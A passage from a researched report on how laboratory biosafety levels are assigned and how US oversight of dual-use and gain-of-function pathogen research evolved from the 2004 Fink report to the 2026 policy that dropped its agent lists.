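Suppose, with invented numbers, that BSL-2 laboratories had 250 infections in a million worker-years and BSL-3 laboratories had 40 in 50,000. BSL-2 would have about six times as many infections, but BSL-3 would have more than three times the infection rate (0.8 per 1,000 worker-years against 0.25). If the hours worked were different, BSL-2 could have the higher rate. Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites counts of 110, 69 and 43 BSL-4 laboratories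 worldwide from three sources, and there is no comprehensive international registry.

The numerator is also unreliable. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. In the 2023 review, 79% of the infections were in North America, which probably reflects who publishes reports more than who has accidents.

Canada has better data because its licensed laboratories must report incidents with pathogens in Groups 2 to 4. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 361 exposures between 2016 and 2022, affecting 781 people, of whom 25 had confirmed or suspected illness. The annual rate rose from 5.15 exposures per 100 licences in 2016 to 9.44 in 2018, then fell to 3.72 in 2022. Because these are rates rather than counts, they can reveal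 a trend. They can't be used to rank the biosafety levels, because they combine all levels and don't account for how many people work under each licence.

The evidence is better on how severe accidents become. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,126 incidents, of which 81 led to a death and 148 to an outbreak of five or more cases. The odds of a death were about 32 times as high for Group 4 pathogens as for the comparison group. Outbreaks depended more on the operation and its setting, such as leaks through wastewater or aerosols. Higher containment was associated with less severe outcomes.

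This suggests that Risk Groups capture lethality fairly well, though people are also more likely to report fatal accidents. It less strongly supports using Risk Groups to decide how much protection people near the laboratory need, which depends heavily on what the laboratory is doing.

### How NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA

The best-documented correction of over-classification in biosafety applied to a whole class of experiments, those covered by NIH's 1976 rules on recombinant DNA. The drafters expected to revise the rules as knowledge grew, but they set no procedure for doing so.

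Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, thought the rules needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he blames the make-up of the drafting group. Molecular biologists had written the rules without enough advice from experts on infection, who knew that *E. coli* K-12 was unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. K-12 is a laboratory strain of a gut bacterium, and about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used it to carry foreign genes.

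NIH's advisory committee began a revision in January 1977. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, helped in June by bringing together old and new information on the bacteria used in these experiments. Specialists in viruses and plant diseases later reviewed other parts of the draft. The evidence was therefore mostly about whether the feared harm could happen at all, and nobody had infection rates for the different containment levels. Under the threshold rule, the fall in p was enough to justify a lower tier, even though a true epidemic would have been as harmful as before.

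In May 1977, Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and a separate lawsuit tried to block an experiment NIH had planned to assess the risk. At a public hearing that December on revising the rules, most critics objected to NIH's procedures, though some strongly challenged particular containment levels. Fredrickson, who is not a neutral source, concedes that NIH should have included a way to revise the rules from the start. The rules hardly changed for two and a half years, until the first revision took effect in January 1979.

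That revision exempted many experiments and reduced containment for others. It also suggested that the burden of proof should fall on those who wanted special precautions, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate. A lack of evidence, which had been a reason for strictness in 1976, now favoured leniency.

The revision also set out a procedure for further changes. Anyone's proposal had to appear in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, and NIH's director then decided. Changes came much faster after that, as Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records:

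| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments; many researchers need to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for experiments with additional host cells |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | General revision that keeps the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The last of these followed a dispute about how far to relax the rules. In 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning them into a voluntary code, with lower containment for most experiments and no penalties. A working group disagreed, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, drafted an alternative that kept the rules binding and required prior review of certain experiments. The advisory committee chose her version by 17 votes to 3.

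NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions Under Section III-F-6* exempts work that does not present "a significant risk to health or the environment". The exemptions cover specific systems, including particular laboratory strains of bacteria and yeast, rather than genetic engineering in general. NIH could relax controls on these systems because researchers had learned a great deal about a few organisms that almost all of them used. A rare pathogen like *Orientia* attracts much less study, so an error in its classification can last for decades.

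### Why WHO stopped equating Risk Group with biosafety level

Moving a pathogen to another risk group corrects its biosafety level for every procedure at once. WHO went further in its 2020 manual and dropped the automatic link between risk group and biosafety level.

Part of the reason was technical. Many laboratories once diagnosed infections by growing the microbe, which multiplies the hazard, but now look for its genetic material. *WHO publishes latest manual on biosafety in laboratories* (WHO, 2021) gives COVID-19 as an example. People ran rapid tests outside laboratories, while growing the virus called for heightened controls. A single level for the virus would have been too strict for the tests or too loose for the cultures.

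Money was another reason. If a poor country has to build a high-containment room for every Group 3 pathogen, it may be unable to maintain the rooms, or may go without the tests. WHO also cites reviews that attribute most recent laboratory infections to human factors, which expensive engineering does little to address.

The manual replaces the four levels with core requirements for all laboratories, heightened control measures for riskier work and maximum containment for the most dangerous work. A laboratory gathers information about the microbe, the procedure and its staff, then judges how likely an accident is and how serious it would be. It selects controls on that basis and reviews them later. The laboratory can add one heightened control measure without adopting all of them.

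WHO had no measured infection rates to show that the manual's approach is safer than the old system. Some of the manual's contributors, including Blacksell and two of his co-authors on the 2023 review, also argue for it elsewhere. The reasoning is still sound, because a pathogen's properties do not determine how much of it a procedure releases into the air.

### An eight-step method

WHO's approach leaves each laboratory to turn a description of its work into a decision. Cena-Diez (2026), in *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, offers a way to standardise this:

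1. Identify the pathogen and its Risk Group.
2. List the procedures and find the riskiest one.
3. Rate exposure as low, moderate or high, from the aerosols, the volume and the concentration. The worst of the three ratings decides.
4. Check nine other conditions, such as the operator's experience and the state of the building. If two or more are unfavourable, consider a higher level.
5. Combine the likelihood of exposure with the severity of the disease.
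6. Read the biosafety level from a table.
7. Choose the specific controls.
8. Write up the decision, submit it to the institution's biosafety committee, and review it within a year.

The table for step 6, slightly simplified, is:

| Risk Group | Low exposure | Moderate exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BSL-1 | BSL-1 | BSL-2 practices for the risky step |
| 2 | BSL-2 | BSL-2 | BSL-2+ |
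| 3 | BSL-2+ under strict conditions, otherwise BSL-3 | BSL-3 | BSL-3 |
| 3, with documented attenuation | BSL-2+ | BSL-2+ or BSL-3 | BSL-3 |
| 4 | BSL-4 | BSL-4 | BSL-4 |

BSL-2+ is a BSL-2 room with stricter working rules. Staff must use a safety cabinet for everything, wear double gloves and eye protection, use respirators for procedures that create aerosols, and have documented training in the procedure. A laboratory can adopt it without the rebuilding that BSL-3 would require. BSL-2+ is not an official level, and Cena-Diez advises laboratories to use BSL-3 wherever regulators do not recognise an intermediate one.

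The method can assign different levels to different work with the same pathogen, which a list of pathogens cannot do. HIV, for example, is in Group 3 but does not spread through the air. Cena-Diez assigns routine infection of cells with HIV to BSL-2+ and the preparation of large, concentrated batches of the virus to BSL-3.

The word "reproducible" in the title is premature, because nobody has yet tested whether different assessors reach the same answer. Cena-Diez plans a trial with at least ten specialists from three institutions, who would each assess 10 to 15 scenarios. The measure would be kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

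κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The target is 0.60. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, two assessors would have to agree on 80% of cases to reach it.

The only support so far is six worked examples, and one of them shows how easily the result can change. For growing tuberculosis bacteria from patients' samples, Cena-Diez lists two unfavourable conditions, daily work and a hardy microbe, but counts only one. The rule in step 4 therefore doesn't apply, and the work is assigned to BSL-2+. A second assessor who counted both would have to consider BSL-3, which CDC and NIH also recommend for tuberculosis cultures. Cena-Diez acknowledges that the cut-offs for volume and concentration are rules of thumb. All nine conditions also have equal weight, although some surely matter more.

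### What case-by-case assessment demands

The main objection to all such methods is that they depend on the skill of the people who apply them. Estimating how much aerosol a procedure creates takes training that junior researchers seldom have, and Cena-Diez wants a biosafety officer to check every assessment before the committee sees it. A full assessment takes three to six hours. WHO remarks that a well-engineered laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker", and that applies to risk assessment as much as to laboratory work.

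Many places do not have the specialists. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that 32 of the 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements. These countries are among those that stand to save the most money from flexible rules, but they may also be the least able to apply them safely. A fixed list gives a novice the same answer as an expert. That answer is sometimes wrong, but a short-staffed laboratory can't persuade itself that less expensive controls are enough.

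The SARS escapes from BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories showed that fixed tiers also depend on skilled staff, so a list cannot replace training, but it can serve as a default. In Cena-Diez's table, ordinary Group 3 pathogens stay at BSL-3 unless the laboratory justifies BSL-2+ in writing, persuades its committee, adds the extra controls and documents that its staff are competent. Whoever wants less containment must make the case for it, the reverse of NIH's approach in 1978. The stricter default suits a pathogen about which little is known, and a laboratory without a specialist can use it as it stands.

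## How did dual-use research policy decide which experiments to control, from 2004 to 2024?

Biosafety levels control how people handle a pathogen inside a laboratory. They can't stop a stranger from reading the published results and repeating the work elsewhere. They are also based on the pathogen as it already exists, but some experiments deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous. American officials developed dual-use research policy to deal with both problems. The policy classifies an experiment by its possible results, so someone has to predict them before the experiment is done.

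### The Fink report and the bird flu papers

In 2001, scientists reported that they had made a strain of mousepox, a virus that infects mice, that could overcome vaccination. Some people feared that terrorists could alter smallpox in a similar way, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In 2004, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should review before anyone carries them out or publishes the details. It defined them by their effects, such as making a vaccine useless or a disease more contagious, rather than by pathogen. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB),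 which helped to establish the term dual-use research of concern (DURC).

Federal agencies still had no common procedure for finding such research among the projects they funded. That became a problem in 2011, when two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. With NIH funding, they had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. H5N1 seldom infects people and does not spread easily among them, but the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died.

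In December 2011, NSABB advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Many flu researchers objected that people monitoring outbreaks needed to know which mutations to look for. Critics of the work worried about accidents as well as someone copying it. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised manuscripts and recommended publishing both, unanimously for the American paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Dutch one. The Secretary of Health and Human Services agreed in April, as a notice listed in NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* shows, and both papers appeared in full.

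The altered viruses already existed by the time NSABB saw the papers, so the only safeguard left was to withhold part of the text. A review before funding could have led the funder to change the design of the experiments or refuse the money.

### A listed agent and a listed effect

The government issued its first DURC policy that same March. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) told federal agencies to search their own projects for research that met two conditions. The work had to involve at least one of 15 agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, botulinum toxin and highly pathogenic bird flu. It also had to produce, aim to produce or be reasonably likely to produce at least one of seven effects, which are close to the Fink committee's:

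| Fink report (2004) | 2012 policy |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or immunisation without a clinical or agricultural reason |
| Make a microbe resist useful drugs | Make an agent resist treatment or prevention, or help it evade detection |
| Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Make an agent's consequences more harmful |
| Make a pathogen more transmissible | Increase an agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
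| Change which hosts it infects | Change which hosts or tissues it infects |
| Help it evade diagnosis or detection | (Combined with resistance, above) |
| Enable someone to turn it into a weapon | (No separate category) |
| | Make a host population more susceptible |
| | Recreate an eradicated or extinct agent on the list |

Let A mean that the work involves a listed agent and E that it has at least one listed effect. Let D mean that the work fits the definition of DURC, which requires that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Then:

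- An agency examines the project if A and E.
- The project is DURC, and needs safeguards, if A and E and D.

Because of the "and", failing either half of the trigger was enough to keep a project out:

| Federally funded project | Listed agent (A)? | Listed effect (E)? | Examined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a disinfectant against Ebola virus | Yes | No | No |
| Making the SARS coronavirus more transmissible | No | Yes | No |
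| Making H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sequencing a common cold virus | No | No | No |

The policy's list of 15 agents included no coronavirus, although SARS had spread to 29 countries in 2003 and later escaped from laboratories. It did include anthrax, which rarely passes from one person to another. Policymakers had picked the agents they thought posed "the greatest risk of deliberate misuse", so the list was better suited to preventing bioterrorism than to preventing a pandemic that starts with an accident. The list also left out mousepox, so the policy would not have covered the mousepox experiment that had worried people in 2001.

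A list determined which projects counted as DURC, but the agency worked out a separate risk mitigation plan with the researchers for each one. The plan could change the experiment's design, add containment, call for tests of whether existing drugs and vaccines worked against the resulting agent, or settle how and when to publish. If these measures were inadequate, the agency could ask for voluntary cuts to a paper, classify the research or end the funding. Agencies had to check progress reports as well as proposals, since an experiment can have effects that nobody predicted.

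### Why the list stayed short

The 2012 policy relied on officials in Washington, who saw projects mostly through paperwork. In September 2014 the government added a second policy, effective a year later, that made universities and other institutions share the oversight. Researchers had to flag projects that met the same two conditions, and a committee at their institution, called an institutional review entity, had to assess them. An institution with federal life-science funding had to apply the policy to all its work on the 15 agents, including work the government didn't fund.

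The White House had asked the public whether to widen the policy's scope, perhaps to every select agent or to all the life sciences. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) counts 18 comments on this, of which eleven favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven favoured expansion. Eight commenters warned that a wider scope would harm research. One institution that already checked all its recombinant DNA and BSL-3 work for dual-use concerns expected no extra burden, and one commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and relying on the seven effects.

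The office kept all 15 agents and seven effects because many institutions would be new to this kind of review, and said it would reconsider once they had some experience. That was a sensible way to start, but the government did not publish a longer list until 2024. Until then, institutions could also choose to look for DURC beyond the list. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page from the preparedness agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), says that such research may exist but that federal oversight did not cover it.

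### The funding pause and P3CO

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and smallpox at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability, and most of them are harmless. The pause applied only to work that researchers expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. (MERS is another coronavirus, with a death rate of about 35%.) NIH identified 21 affected projects.

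NSABB studied the risks during the pause and concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely work that could generate a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The White House turned this into guidance in January 2017, and HHS put it into practice that December with its potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight (P3CO) framework. No other department set up such a process.

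P3CO defined the pathogens it covered by their properties instead of listing them. A potential pandemic pathogen was likely to be highly transmissible, to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and to be highly virulent. It counted as *enhanced* if it resulted from someone increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. HHS excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous, along with surveillance and vaccine development.

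The procedure was:

1. The funding agency, such as NIH, decides whether a proposal is "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.
2. If so, it refers the proposal to a review group of HHS officials from several disciplines.
3. The group applies eight criteria. They include whether the benefits justify the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory can do the work safely.
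4. The group makes a recommendation, which is not binding.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the work, and on what conditions.

The review group could consider only the proposals that the agency referred to it in step 1. The agency deciding whether to refer a project also wanted to fund it, although NIH assigned the decision to internal committees.

### Four referrals in seven and a half years

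Between December 2017 and July 2025, NIH referred four projects to the review group. The other HHS agencies referred none.

| Project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Two bird flu projects, funded in 2013 and paused in 2014 | Reviewed in 2018 and allowed to continue with extra conditions |
| An influenza project, referred in 2019 | Funded after the researchers removed the enhanced-pathogen work |
| A project referred in 2024 | Not funded |

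Official accounts differ on the group's verdict on the 2019 project. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* records that the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the group found the project acceptable with more safeguards, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. The riskiest part did not go ahead in either account, but it is odd that the public record is unclear about a verdict when there were so few cases.

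Four is very few compared with the roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving the 15 DURC agents that NIH told GAO it supported each year. Most of those would not have enhanced an agent, though, so they are not a count of missed referrals. Perhaps very few people wanted to do this kind of research. Some may also have changed their plans to avoid a review, since the NIH institute that funds most of this work let applicants remove the relevant experiments. That would count as a success for the policy, but HHS did not publish how many projects researchers withdrew or altered. NIH may also have failed to refer projects it should have.

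### Why the Wuhan work never reached the review group

The best-known project that NIH did not refer was a study of bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, received nearly $8 million from NIH between 2014 and 2021 and passed some of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In part of the research, scientists combined pieces of different bat coronaviruses into hybrids, or chimeras, and found that these could infect human cells.

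NIH officials gave GAO two reasons for leaving the grant outside P3CO. Nobody had shown that these newly found bat viruses infected people, so NIH did not consider them potential pandemic pathogens. NIH also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans. The DURC policies did not apply either, because their list of agents included no coronaviruses.

Critics think the 2014 pause and later P3CO should both have covered this work. The Congressional Research Service reports that others disagree, saying the work enhanced nothing because the original virus could already infect human cells. NIH had a reasonable case under P3CO's wording, but that wording was poorly suited to unknown viruses. The project aimed to find out whether bat coronaviruses might threaten people, and NIH used the lack of an answer as a reason not to send the project for review.

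NIH did notice a risk in the grant's second year, when EcoHealth reported that it had made SARS-like chimeras. NIH added a condition that work on the chimeras must stop if they grew by more than a set amount. Basing a safeguard on results is a good way to handle an experiment that is hard to predict, but it depends on prompt reporting. In January 2023, the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* that NIH had identified potential risks in the research but failed to monitor it effectively. According to The Intercept (2023), the audit also found that EcoHealth had failed to notify NIH immediately when it should have.

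None of this establishes where COVID-19 came from. In December 2024, a House subcommittee's majority concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely cause, while its minority thought a natural origin and an accident both remained plausible. The referral decision would be questionable even if the pandemic had begun in the wild, because it relied on a definition that did not work for viruses nobody had studied yet.

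### What the auditors and NSABB concluded

In 2023, GAO mainly criticized HHS for never defining "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were already clear, though NIH's infectious disease institute had written guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion.

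Both readings set the threshold far too high when the possible harm is a pandemic. With the costs in the earlier virus example, an expected loss of $5 billion put the threshold at only 0.075%. An agency that waits until an enhanced pathogen is more likely than not to result uses a threshold over 600 times as high.

GAO also found that HHS would not disclose who sat in the review group or how it applied the criteria. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, which is a good reason to withhold members' names but not their qualifications. GAO recommended that HHS set a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and be more open, but HHS had implemented neither recommendation by December 2025.

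The auditors also found that HHS could not add the virus that causes COVID-19 to the select agent list without burdening the hospitals and laboratories fighting the pandemic, because the law allowed exemptions for at most 60 days. In November 2021, after an institution volunteered that it was planning work that might enhance the virus, HHS added only chimeras that combined the virus with the original SARS virus. A year later, researchers at Boston University described a chimera of two COVID-19 strains. The rule did not cover this chimera because it contained nothing from the original SARS virus.

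NSABB was more critical of P3CO's definitions than of its review procedure. In preliminary findings, NSABB (2022) judged the department-level review generally appropriate as designed. But *NIH Biosecurity Advisers Urge Tighter Oversight* (Achenbach, 2023), in the *Washington Post*, reported that the board's working groups also wanted P3CO to cover pathogens that are extremely transmissible but less deadly, such as the COVID-19 virus. P3CO covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. This left out a serious danger, because a disease that kills 1% of the people it infects can kill far more people than one that kills 60%, if it infects enough people.

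### The case for narrow triggers

Biologists routinely change which cells or hosts a microbe can infect, so a rule covering every such experiment would also send much harmless work to committees. The Congressional Research Service warns that a broad definition could disrupt health and bioenergy research unrelated to pandemics, or push it to countries with looser rules. Supporters of the existing policies argued that the oversight in place was enough because so few projects involved enhanced pandemic pathogens.

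The research may also be valuable, though people disagree about how much. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that risky gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely come from such research, but this is only mildly reassuring because the field is small.

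The argument for narrow triggers is strongest for burdensome controls, such as those that delay or forbid an experiment, and much weaker for a brief check. In an invented example, a check costs $5,000 in staff time and prevents $5 million of expected harm when a project is dangerous. The check is worth making if more than one project in 1,000 is dangerous. A policy could therefore combine a wide trigger for a brief check with a narrow one for full review. Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, a project skipped even the brief check if it didn't involve a listed agent or toxin.

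### Category 1 and Category 2

In May 2024 the White House merged the DURC policies and P3CO into one policy with two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dual-use research of concern | Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential |
| Trigger | A listed agent or toxin, at least one of nine listed outcomes, and a judgement that the work is DURC | An experiment that makes a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or better at overcoming existing immunity, so that it could cause a pandemic and pose a significant threat |
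| Reviewers | The institution and the funding agency | The institution, the funding agency and the department above it |

Category 1 research still had to involve both a listed agent and a listed effect, but both lists grew longer. The agent list now covered every select agent, which added the SARS virus, and Virginia Tech's guidance warned researchers that any quantity of a select agent toxin counted. The final judgement, a separate step in Texas Tech University's guidance, also became easier to satisfy. The 2012 definition had required that someone could "directly" misapply the results, with "broad" consequences. The new definition, as given in the University of Central Florida's *Category 1* (2025), drops the word "broad" and covers results that someone could misuse with no or only minor modification.

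Category 2 lowered the severity threshold from high virulence to "moderate to severe disease". It also applied regardless of which pathogen an experiment started with. That would have weakened NIH's first argument about the bat viruses, that nobody had shown they infected people. NIH could still have made its second argument, that it expected no enhancement, so relying on a forecast of the experiment's result remained the policy's weak point.

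Both categories applied only to federally funded research. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but Executive Order 14292, issued the day before, required agencies to revise or replace it.

### What biosafety staff thought of the 2024 policy

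Nobody can tell how well the new categories would have sorted real projects, but there is evidence of what the people who would have had to use them thought. For *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) coded by theme more than 200,000 words of transcripts from a two-day workshop held in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024. The 45 participants were mostly biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers from universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories. They spent one day on DURC and the other on enhanced pathogens, in 16 small-group sessions and two large ones.

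Most participants supported the policy's aims, but many did not know how to apply it. They asked what "directly", "reasonably" and "highly transmissible" meant, and one suggested borrowing the graded confidence levels that intelligence agencies use. Another feared having to review every *E. coli* experiment on campus that altered its host range. That was probably a misreading, because the policy covered such experiments only if they also involved a listed agent. If a professional could misread the trigger that badly, other institutions would probably have made similar mistakes.

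Participants were just as unsure about the safeguards. The policy required a risk mitigation plan, but they could not tell whether that meant changing the organism, restricting publication or abandoning the project. They also did not know what federal inspectors would look for. They complained that the government had provided no money for the extra work, and some expected the policy to produce paperwork without making anyone safer. One predicted that researchers would become "wordsmiths" who describe their experiments in terms that avoid triggering the policy.

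Gillum and colleagues chose the participants by invitation, so the findings do not show how common these views are in the profession. The participants were also judging a policy that had not yet come into force, and they would have had to do the extra work it required. Their complaints about vague wording are still credible, because GAO had made the same criticism of P3CO. A stronger test would have been to give several committees the same proposals and compare their decisions, as Cena-Diez plans to do for biosafety levels.

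Participants did not agree on a remedy. One wanted a list of agents because people need guidance, but worried that everything outside it would then be "automatically okay".

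## Why did the United States replace its lists with a general test in 2026?

In July 2026 the US government stopped using a list of agents to decide which experiments needed oversight. An experiment on any microbe or toxin, listed or not, can now count as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, depending on what it might produce and how much harm could follow. Researchers and committees therefore have to make difficult judgements about consequences for far more projects than before.

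### What the executive order asked for

President Trump began the change on 5 May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order said the Biden administration had allowed dangerous research with too little oversight, and had funded life-science research in China and other countries where the United States could not count on safety rules being enforced. It did not criticise lists. It called for an end to federal funding of DGOF research in such countries and a suspension at home until a new policy was ready. It gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed that deadline by more than ten months.

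The order's definition of DGOF research had already dropped the 2012 policy's list of agents. It covered work on any infectious agent or toxin that could have "significant societal consequences" and that sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, which closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy.

Neither the order nor the 2026 policy gives a reason for dropping the list of agents, but the earlier record supplies a good one. The 2012 list had no coronaviruses, and the government took 12 years to publish a longer list. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as quickly as science, and argued for flexible oversight. A definition that names no agents doesn't need to be amended whenever scientists discover a new virus.

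### The new trigger

The U.S. Government policy, dated 20 July 2026 and released eight days later, applies its DGOF rules when a project meets three conditions:

- **A biological agent.** This means any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or materials, or damage natural resources.
- **One of seven outcomes.** These are almost the same as the order's, and include greater spread, resistance to treatment and a changed host range.
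- **Possible "significant negative societal consequences".** These are substantial harms to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or a similar critical system.

The definition of an agent excludes very little, since even ordinary gut bacteria can cause disease outside the gut. The outcomes exclude more, but changes in host range or drug resistance are common in routine microbiology. The 2012 policy excused work that disrupted immunity for a clinical or agricultural reason, but the new one does not. Whether the policy covers an experiment therefore depends mostly on the judgement about consequences.

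The policy gives examples to guide that judgement but sets no threshold in deaths or money. One example, a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, is a fairly high bar, while another, trade losses for an important farm commodity, could be a low one. Dangerous information can count as well as dangerous organisms.

A project that meets the conditions falls into one of two categories:

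| | DGOF research | Potential DGOF research |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The research seeks it, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it | The research could potentially result in it |
| Consequences | Could be significant | Could be significant |
| Federal funding | Prohibited | Allowed only after independent review, to ensure the work is not DGOF research |

The categories use the same test of severity but differ in how likely or intended the outcome is, which can produce odd results. Suppose one project aims to widen the host range of a crop fungus, which could cost exporters a lot of money, and another has a small but real chance of accidentally producing a pandemic virus. Under a literal reading, the policy bans the fungus project and sends the virus project to review.

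The policy improves on P3CO's undefined phrase "reasonably anticipated". It says research has "the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". The experts need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible and highly unlikely does not count. This standard is much closer to the low threshold that a possible pandemic justifies. However, the policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates a ban from a review, so a project with a 10% chance of a listed outcome could be either banned or reviewed.

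The policy is also unclear about whether a large enough benefit can take an experiment out of the prohibited category. A footnote calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the possible harm. Elsewhere, the policy states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

The government has dropped its list of pathogens, but it will keep lists of countries, institutions and people under a separate part of the policy that covers international research. That part bars funding for life-science work in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern abroad, whatever the experiment. Officials must publish the lists, as appropriate, and update them at least once a year.

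### From attestation to award

A proposal for federal funding goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the work meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
2. If the work may qualify, the researcher and the institutional review entity complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying. The entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
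3. The funding agency checks the attestations of proposals it is considering, and looks for DGOF or potential DGOF research that the applicants missed.
4. If the agency is considering a potential DGOF project, the researcher and the review entity write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment as needed to ensure that no DGOF research takes place.
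5. A single independent third-party review body for the whole government examines these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. Agency heads can ask for a faster review, normally within 30 days, in a declared emergency or for work critical to national security.
6. The agency decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the institution's review entity checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

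If a project later appears to meet the definition of DGOF research, the researcher must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. NIH put a similar condition on EcoHealth's grant, but this one has a firm deadline and applies to every project.

The path corrects some of P3CO's weaknesses. It covers every federal agency that funds life-science research, whereas only HHS had adopted P3CO. The review body must provide its members' names and publish an annual report. Calling the body "independent" is generous, though, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials will sit on it beside outside experts. The body makes a recommendation, but the agency that wants to fund the work appears to make the final decision.

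The rules also cover some privately funded work. An institution that receives federal life-science money must evaluate all its life-science research and report each year any DGOF or potential DGOF projects that have other funding. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal money to follow equivalent procedures. The executive order had called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but the 2026 policy leaves that to a working group and says a complete ban would need new legislation.

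### Audits and penalties

Under P3CO, the review group saw only the projects that agencies chose to refer, so nobody could tell how many it had missed. The new review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. These audits are the first mechanism in the American policies that could measure under-classification.

How well an audit works depends on the size of the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers submit 20,000 negative attestations in a year and ten are wrong. A 25% audit would cover 5,000 of them and include two or three of the wrong ones on average. The chance of missing all ten would be 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. A 1% audit would cover only 200 and miss all ten about 90% of the time.

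The larger audit would require checking about 20 attestations every working day, and auditors could still miss errors in the ones they checked. The policy caps audits at 25% and sets no minimum, so the review body could comply by auditing nothing.

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution. Award terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's payments, in the sense used in the False Claims Act, so a false certification could lead to a fraud claim.

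These penalties can apply to someone who fails to recognise unexpected DGOF research, as well as to someone who lies about it. A cautious institution therefore has a reason to flag doubtful projects, since an unnecessary flag mostly means extra paperwork and time. An individual researcher may prefer not to flag them, because a positive attestation can end in a ban, and nobody knows yet which incentive will be stronger.

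The Office of Science and Technology Policy must review the policy at least every four years, taking account of new technology and problems with implementation, though a review may not lead to a revision. Funding agencies must also report each year on reviewed projects and include any suggestions for changing the process.

### Designing an agent on a computer

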